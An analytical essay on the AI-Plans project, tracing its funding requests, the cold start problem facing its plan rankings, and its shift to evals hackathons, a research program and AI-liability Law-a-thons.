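AI-Plans needs voters to produce its ranking, and in 2023 Austin Chen doubted that it would find them. Chen declined to fund its first request on Manifund, writing that coordination sites are very hard to establish because of the cold start problem, in which a site that is useful only when many people use it gives its first visitors little reason to come back. Chen explicitly did not judge the idea itself. But Kumar had no established connections or record of successful projects, and Chen thought that even a good idea would not attract enough users without them.

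The problem is worse for AI-Plans' scores than for its catalogue. The team can fill the catalogue by itself, and a reader can use it even if nobody else visits. Each plan the team added improved the catalogue but made the ranking harder to complete, because the new plan also needed critiques and votes. Suppose a score means little until a plan has three critiques with ten votes on each. A site with 100 plans then needs 300 critiques and 3,000 votes, and a site with the 1,000 plans Kumar first wanted needs ten times as many.

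### Chen's test

Chen might reconsider if Kumar could show substantial interest, meaning "hundreds of users, or a few very passionate users". Kumar replied that four alignment researchers were very interested after less than a week of outreach, and that the creator of aisafety.careers, a careers site, wanted to integrate it with AI-Plans.

This was far fewer than hundreds of users, and it only partly met the easier condition. The four were offering plans and labour, which the site needed, but only one was clearly using it already. Kumar did not say that any of them was writing critiques or voting.

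Chen also advised Kumar to focus on becoming a better software developer, apparently thinking that Kumar had coded the site, although someone else had. Chen's other suggestion was to write criticisms of individual plans and post them on the EA Forum, which would have shown whether people wanted to read such critiques before anyone built a site for them.

In the two later requests, the organizers measured interest by counting contest entries and critiques. They also reported on Manifund in late 2023 that student societies from Edinburgh, Warwick and Victoria would join the next contest. They did not say in either request how many people had accounts, voted or came back regularly, which is what Chen had asked about. Prizes are a sensible way to start such a site because they reward early contributors before there is an audience. But contest entries could account for most of the critiques on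 the site, and people who come for a prize may not return without one.

Chen approved the January 2024 request and wrote on Manifund that AI-Plans had made good progress, for example with its site design. Chen also praised the choice of judges for the December Critique-a-Thon, "such as Nate Soares and Tetraspace". Kumar thanked Chen, said the design still needed a lot of work, and pointed out that Tetraspace had been a participant.

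In 2023, Chen had refused to spend a regrantor's budget on the project. Approving it on Manifund only allowed it to receive other people's money, in this case from Baird and almost certainly Greg Colbourn, so the approval did not reverse that refusal. Neither of Chen's reasons for approval concerned how many people used the site, and one of the two judges Chen admired had not judged anything. The comment is good evidence that the project looked better than it had six months earlier, but Chen did not withdraw the prediction that few people would use it.

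### Ruby's advice to build less

Ruby, the LessWrong team member, was friendlier to the idea but also put adoption first among its challenges. The site needed enough of the right people to add plans, criticize them and keep the entries up to date. It also had to be useful enough for them to return, and Ruby thought email subscriptions and reminders would help a lot.

Ruby recommended the approach of *The Lean Startup*, a business book that advises founders to test a small version of a product before building the rest. Kumar's design included karma, bounties, checks for collusion and cash prizes, and Ruby doubted that the team could build them all before the site had users. Ruby advised the team to choose very deliberately what to build first and to start with whatever was most likely to fail. By Ruby's account, that would have meant testing whether suitable people would write and update critiques.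 Fraud would become a serious problem only after they did.

Ruby suggested an even smaller version that would not need a new site. Someone competent would collect the plans in LessWrong's wiki, with an overview page and a page for each plan linking to existing posts and comments about it. LessWrong already had karma, spam protection and many regular readers interested in alignment. It lacked a way to detect duplicate plans, but Ruby thought people could handle those by hand until the collection became popular. Ruby, whose employer ran LessWrong, joked about having "absolutely no self-interested bias" about the proposal.

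The wiki would have avoided much of the cold start problem by putting plans in front of people who were already discussing them. But Kumar would have given up control of the format, including any score for each plan, and authors who don't use LessWrong might have been harder to attract. Kumar replied without taking up the suggestion and promised a full rebuild of the site instead.

Kumar himself later posted a plan on LessWrong to get criticism of it. Under this "meta plan" for solving alignment, researchers would repeatedly try to cheat tests of AI systems' values, use the tests they couldn't cheat to compare training methods, and then develop a theory of why some methods worked better.

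One reader thought the plan was in some ways better than the AI companies' long published plans, but raised two problems. A superintelligent system could find loopholes that the best human researchers had missed, so a test that survived their attacks might still fail. The plan also left out the companies' usual strategy of aligning weaker systems and using them to help align stronger ones. Kumar agreed with the first point and said the plan was only a tool for doing useful theory faster. He dismissed the companies' strategy. The reader disliked it too, but replied that the plan should still give reasons for rejecting it. AI-Plans was meant to produce this kind of exchange, and Kumar got it from an existing forum without a score or a prize.

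### Who runs it, and how does it rank plans?

Another LessWrong commenter had trouble finding out what AI-Plans was. Someone had proposed starting more for-profit AI safety projects to attract venture capital, and Kumar replied that AI-Plans was doing this through its Critique-a-Thons and Law-a-thon. The commenter asked how, and said they had looked at the site without learning who created it, why, what problems it would solve, who moderated it or how it ranked plans. They recommended answering these questions on the site and then posting links on LessWrong. The exchange probably dates from early 2024, since Kumar mentioned the first Law-a-thon in it.

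These were serious omissions for a site that relies on readers trusting its rankings. Readers cannot interpret a plan's score unless they know that it comes from votes on critiques and that some votes count more than others. The team had already explained most of this to potential donors on Manifund and could have used that explanation on the site.

Kumar replied that some writers had just joined and would produce an up-to-date About section. In the meantime, he offered a link to older material on Substack and an internal team document. He said the team was mainly working on the rebuild, which would include features users had asked for, and linked to a preview, warning that it was still broken in many places. He did not explain how a contest for critiques or a legal event would attract venture capital.

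As late as 2025, Brandon, the EA Forum author who wanted one central plan, found no information about the team on the About page. In a later appeal for a designer, Kumar himself acknowledged that AI-Plans was communicating its work "absolutely terribly" and that visitors to the website could not easily tell what the organization had achieved. He blamed his own weakness at design and the attempt to build a peer review platform while running research events.

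It is unclear how much of the promised rebuild reached users. In January 2024 the team listed two new features: critiques of critiques, and annotations that would not require an account with Hypothesis, an outside annotation service. In later updates on LessWrong, Kumar wrote about improving the design and attracting more users, but not about either feature. By the second half of 2025 he was building an events page on a test version of the site because he was dissatisfied with the event service Luma.

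During this later period, a LessWrong user who was asking Kumar about funding called AI-Plans "a pretty cool resource" and could imagine an AI company with an alignment plan using it to see what other ideas existed. This praise was first-hand, unlike most of the endorsements Kumar reported, but the use it described was hypothetical.

### From plans to hackathons

AI-Plans was much more successful at getting people to sign up for events. The organizers' figures do not all measure the same thing, but they show how the activities changed.

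| Date | Activity | Reported participation |
|---|---|---|
| August and September 2023 | First two Critique-a-Thons | Over 40 submissions, then over 70 |
| January and April 2025 | Hackathons on testing AI systems | Over 150 sign-ups each |
| August 2025 | Moonshot Alignment Program | 298 sign-ups |
| October 2025 | Second Law-a-thon | 140 people |

The hackathons asked participants to work on evaluations, or evals, which are tests of what an AI system does. *Join the AI Alignment Evals Hackathon* invited people to join a red team or a blue team and required only basic Python and a general idea of how neural network training works.

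This work suited a short event better than judging whole plans did. A team could run its test on a real system and see whether it worked, which partly answers the sceptic who had told Kumar that nobody can judge a plan because nobody can test it. Guest judge James Hindmarch, who leads the ARENA training programme, was surprised by the quality of the spring entries and called some "incredibly impressive" for the time and money available. The organizers chose to publish that remark, but a workshop at ICML also accepted one team's paper.

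The Moonshot Alignment Program was more ambitious. Teams of three to five would spend five weeks looking for ways to make AI systems do what people want, and for evidence that these would still work for superintelligent systems. They could work on mathematical models of agents, experiments with such models, ideas from neuroscience, better ways to train AI on human preferences, or a topic of their own. The mentors included Abram Demski, an established researcher on the theory of agents, and Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo.

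When a commenter on *Directly Try Solving Alignment for 5 weeks* asked how the programme had turned out, Kumar said he had marketed it acceptably but run it "extremely badly". It started two weeks late, the research guides were not ready, and the event pages and forms had many mistakes. An application link had also failed until a reader reported it.

Much of the delay came from a promise of personal feedback. AI-Plans promised it to the first 186 applicants in *Announcing the Moonshot Alignment Program* and to the first 300 in the LessWrong version, which covered all 298 sign-ups. At 15 minutes each, that is about 75 hours of work. Kumar had expected to delegate it, but found that only he had the time, interest and communication skills. He also lost several days to reviewing software that turned out slower than working by hand.

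Kumar's account is unusually frank and led to specific changes. He planned to announce the next programme at least three months ahead and limit feedback to 100 people, free for the first 50 and $10 each for the others. He said that the first evaluation hackathon had been similarly disorganized and the second had gone really well, so there was some reason to expect improvement. But in January 2024 the team had dismissed the risk of poor coordination. Kumar mentioned good talks and strong applicants in his answer, but no research result.

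The events brought in hundreds of people, the number Chen had asked for in 2023. But these people had signed up to build tests or join research teams, and they didn't need the catalogue for either. Their interest shows that Kumar could attract people, which Chen had doubted, but it doesn't resolve the doubt about whether they would use the site.

### From researchers to lawyers

A commenter on the first Law-a-thon, in early 2024, had already objected that its example, machine unlearning, ignored existing copyright and data-protection law. Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, so a policy built on it would accept unlawful copying and remedy it afterwards. The commenter said this would suit someone who wanted AI companies to keep growing. The comment understated the dispute over whether copyright law forbids such copying everywhere, but a safety organization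 does need to consider whom its proposals would help.

The second Law-a-thon, held in London and online on 25 and 26 October 2025, was openly adversarial towards AI companies. AI-Plans' *AI Safety Law-a-Thon* sets out three problems for teams of lawyers and technical experts. One was to decide who should pay when a system built by several companies discriminates against people. Another was to prepare a countersuit against a large AI company whose contract makes its customers responsible for most risks.

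The third problem was that a court might blame the company that modified a model if tests of the original model did not reproduce the harm. This can be unfair when the fault is rare. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 answers has about a 99% chance of not appearing in a test of 100 answers. Knowing how AI systems fail would help a lawyer here.

A commenter with a legal background saw no sign that the event's organizers had the credentials to persuade busy professionals to give up a weekend, and asked whether AI-Plans had run similar events before. The commenter also saw no reading list, and feared the event would be "a nice social" that achieved little of substance.

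Katalina Hernandez, who was organizing the event with Kumar, replied that she was an experienced industry professional and that most of the lawyers came from her own network or had heard of the event through AI governance groups. She said it was her first event with AI-Plans, but that Kumar had run successful hackathons and the December 2023 contest had reputable judges. She added that confirmed participants would receive preparatory materials.

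Hernandez's network was a good reason to expect lawyers to come, and over 45 had signed up within about two days. Her evidence of experience was less relevant because judging critiques of alignment papers is not legal work. She also did not mention the 2024 Law-a-thon, the closest precedent. The preparatory materials only partly answered the second concern because outsiders could not see their contents.

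Technical researchers were harder to recruit. Hernandez wrote in *AI Safety Law-a-thon* that the event still needed at least 40, and she later asked readers who had liked the announcement why they had not registered. AI-Plans had attracted 298 sign-ups for a technical programme only a few months before. Some of those people may have lacked the right experience, but the shortage suggests that people who joined one activity did not readily join the next, so each change of direction brought back some of the cold start problem.

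The event page lists 140 attendees, though this may count accepted registrations rather than people who turned up. It names the advisers who were to judge the work, but no winning team or finished legal argument. The attendance figure is a reasonable reply to the worry about busy professionals, but the worry about substance remains open.

### Why Kumar turned to legal work

When a LessWrong reader asked what the lawyers wanted to learn, Kumar said that businesses signing contracts with OpenAI accept almost all the liability, and that they needed specific examples of possible damage to use in a countersuit or to negotiate better terms. The reader doubted that alignment researchers could help, because they mostly worry about human extinction, for which legal liability makes little sense.

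Kumar's argument relies on smaller harms that happen before extinction, though the objection is right that nobody would be left to sue after it. By 2026 he was planning courses to help companies' lawyers sue AI developers and negotiate with them. He expected successful cases to set precedents that would make it harder for developers to raise money and pay for large training runs. Better record-keeping by customers would also make early signs of danger easier to catch, and governments would become more likely to shut developers down.

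Each step could fail. Lawyers have to take the course and persuade clients to act, courts have to accept their arguments, and the costs have to be large enough to affect investors. Developers could also respond by buying insurance, raising prices or rewriting their contracts, without making their systems safer. The argument about record-keeping depends on fewer conditions, because a customer can keep better logs without winning a lawsuit.

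The courses have some continuity with the original project. In 2023 Kumar already hoped that low-ranked plans would give people evidence for regulation and discourage engineers from joining careless companies. The courses try to create the same kind of pressure in a different way, and Colbourn, who supported the catalogue because he wanted a pause in AI development, might well prefer this approach. But a lawyer can take the course without reading an alignment plan. Kumar also offered to drop the legal work if a new co-founder had an idea that they both thought would reduce the risk of catastrophe more. His goal was clear enough, but a donor or volunteer could not safely assume that AI-Plans would be doing the same work a year later.

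### Kumar's complaints about funders

Kumar complained in September 2025 that funding for alignment was "so unnecessarily hard to get". He preferred applying to venture capitalists, who asked specific questions about how a project would make money and what proof it had. He thought alignment funders also looked for a certain kind of language but pretended not to. When a reader asked what that language was, he could describe it only as a mixture of how people talk in LessWrong, effective altruism and venture capital.

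Chen's refusal partly supports this complaint, because Chen counted Kumar's lack of established connections against the request, and that practice makes it harder for outsiders to get started. But it also partly contradicts the complaint, because Chen named the evidence that might change the decision, and a user count is the sort of proof a venture capitalist would want. AI-Plans did not provide a user count in its next two requests for site funding.

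Kumar proposed that funders hide applicants' names, to reduce the influence of famous people, and ask applicants for predictions that could be checked later. A commenter replied that an applicant's record is important information, and that a group's achievements last year are a better guide than its predictions for next year. The commenter also warned against discouraging useful changes of plan, arguing that a funder who trusts a group's judgment should let it change direction, while one who only wants a particular product, such as a database of AI safety papers, should specify it in a contract.

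AI-Plans began as something very close to that database and then moved on to other work, so the distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to support it. Kumar's answer was retroactive funding, in which donors pay for useful results after a project produces them. This would reward a small team without connections and leave it free to change direction, but the team would still have to pay for the work in advance. Donors would also need a result they could assess, and the ICML workshop paper from AI-Plans' hackathons was a stronger one than its ranking of plans.
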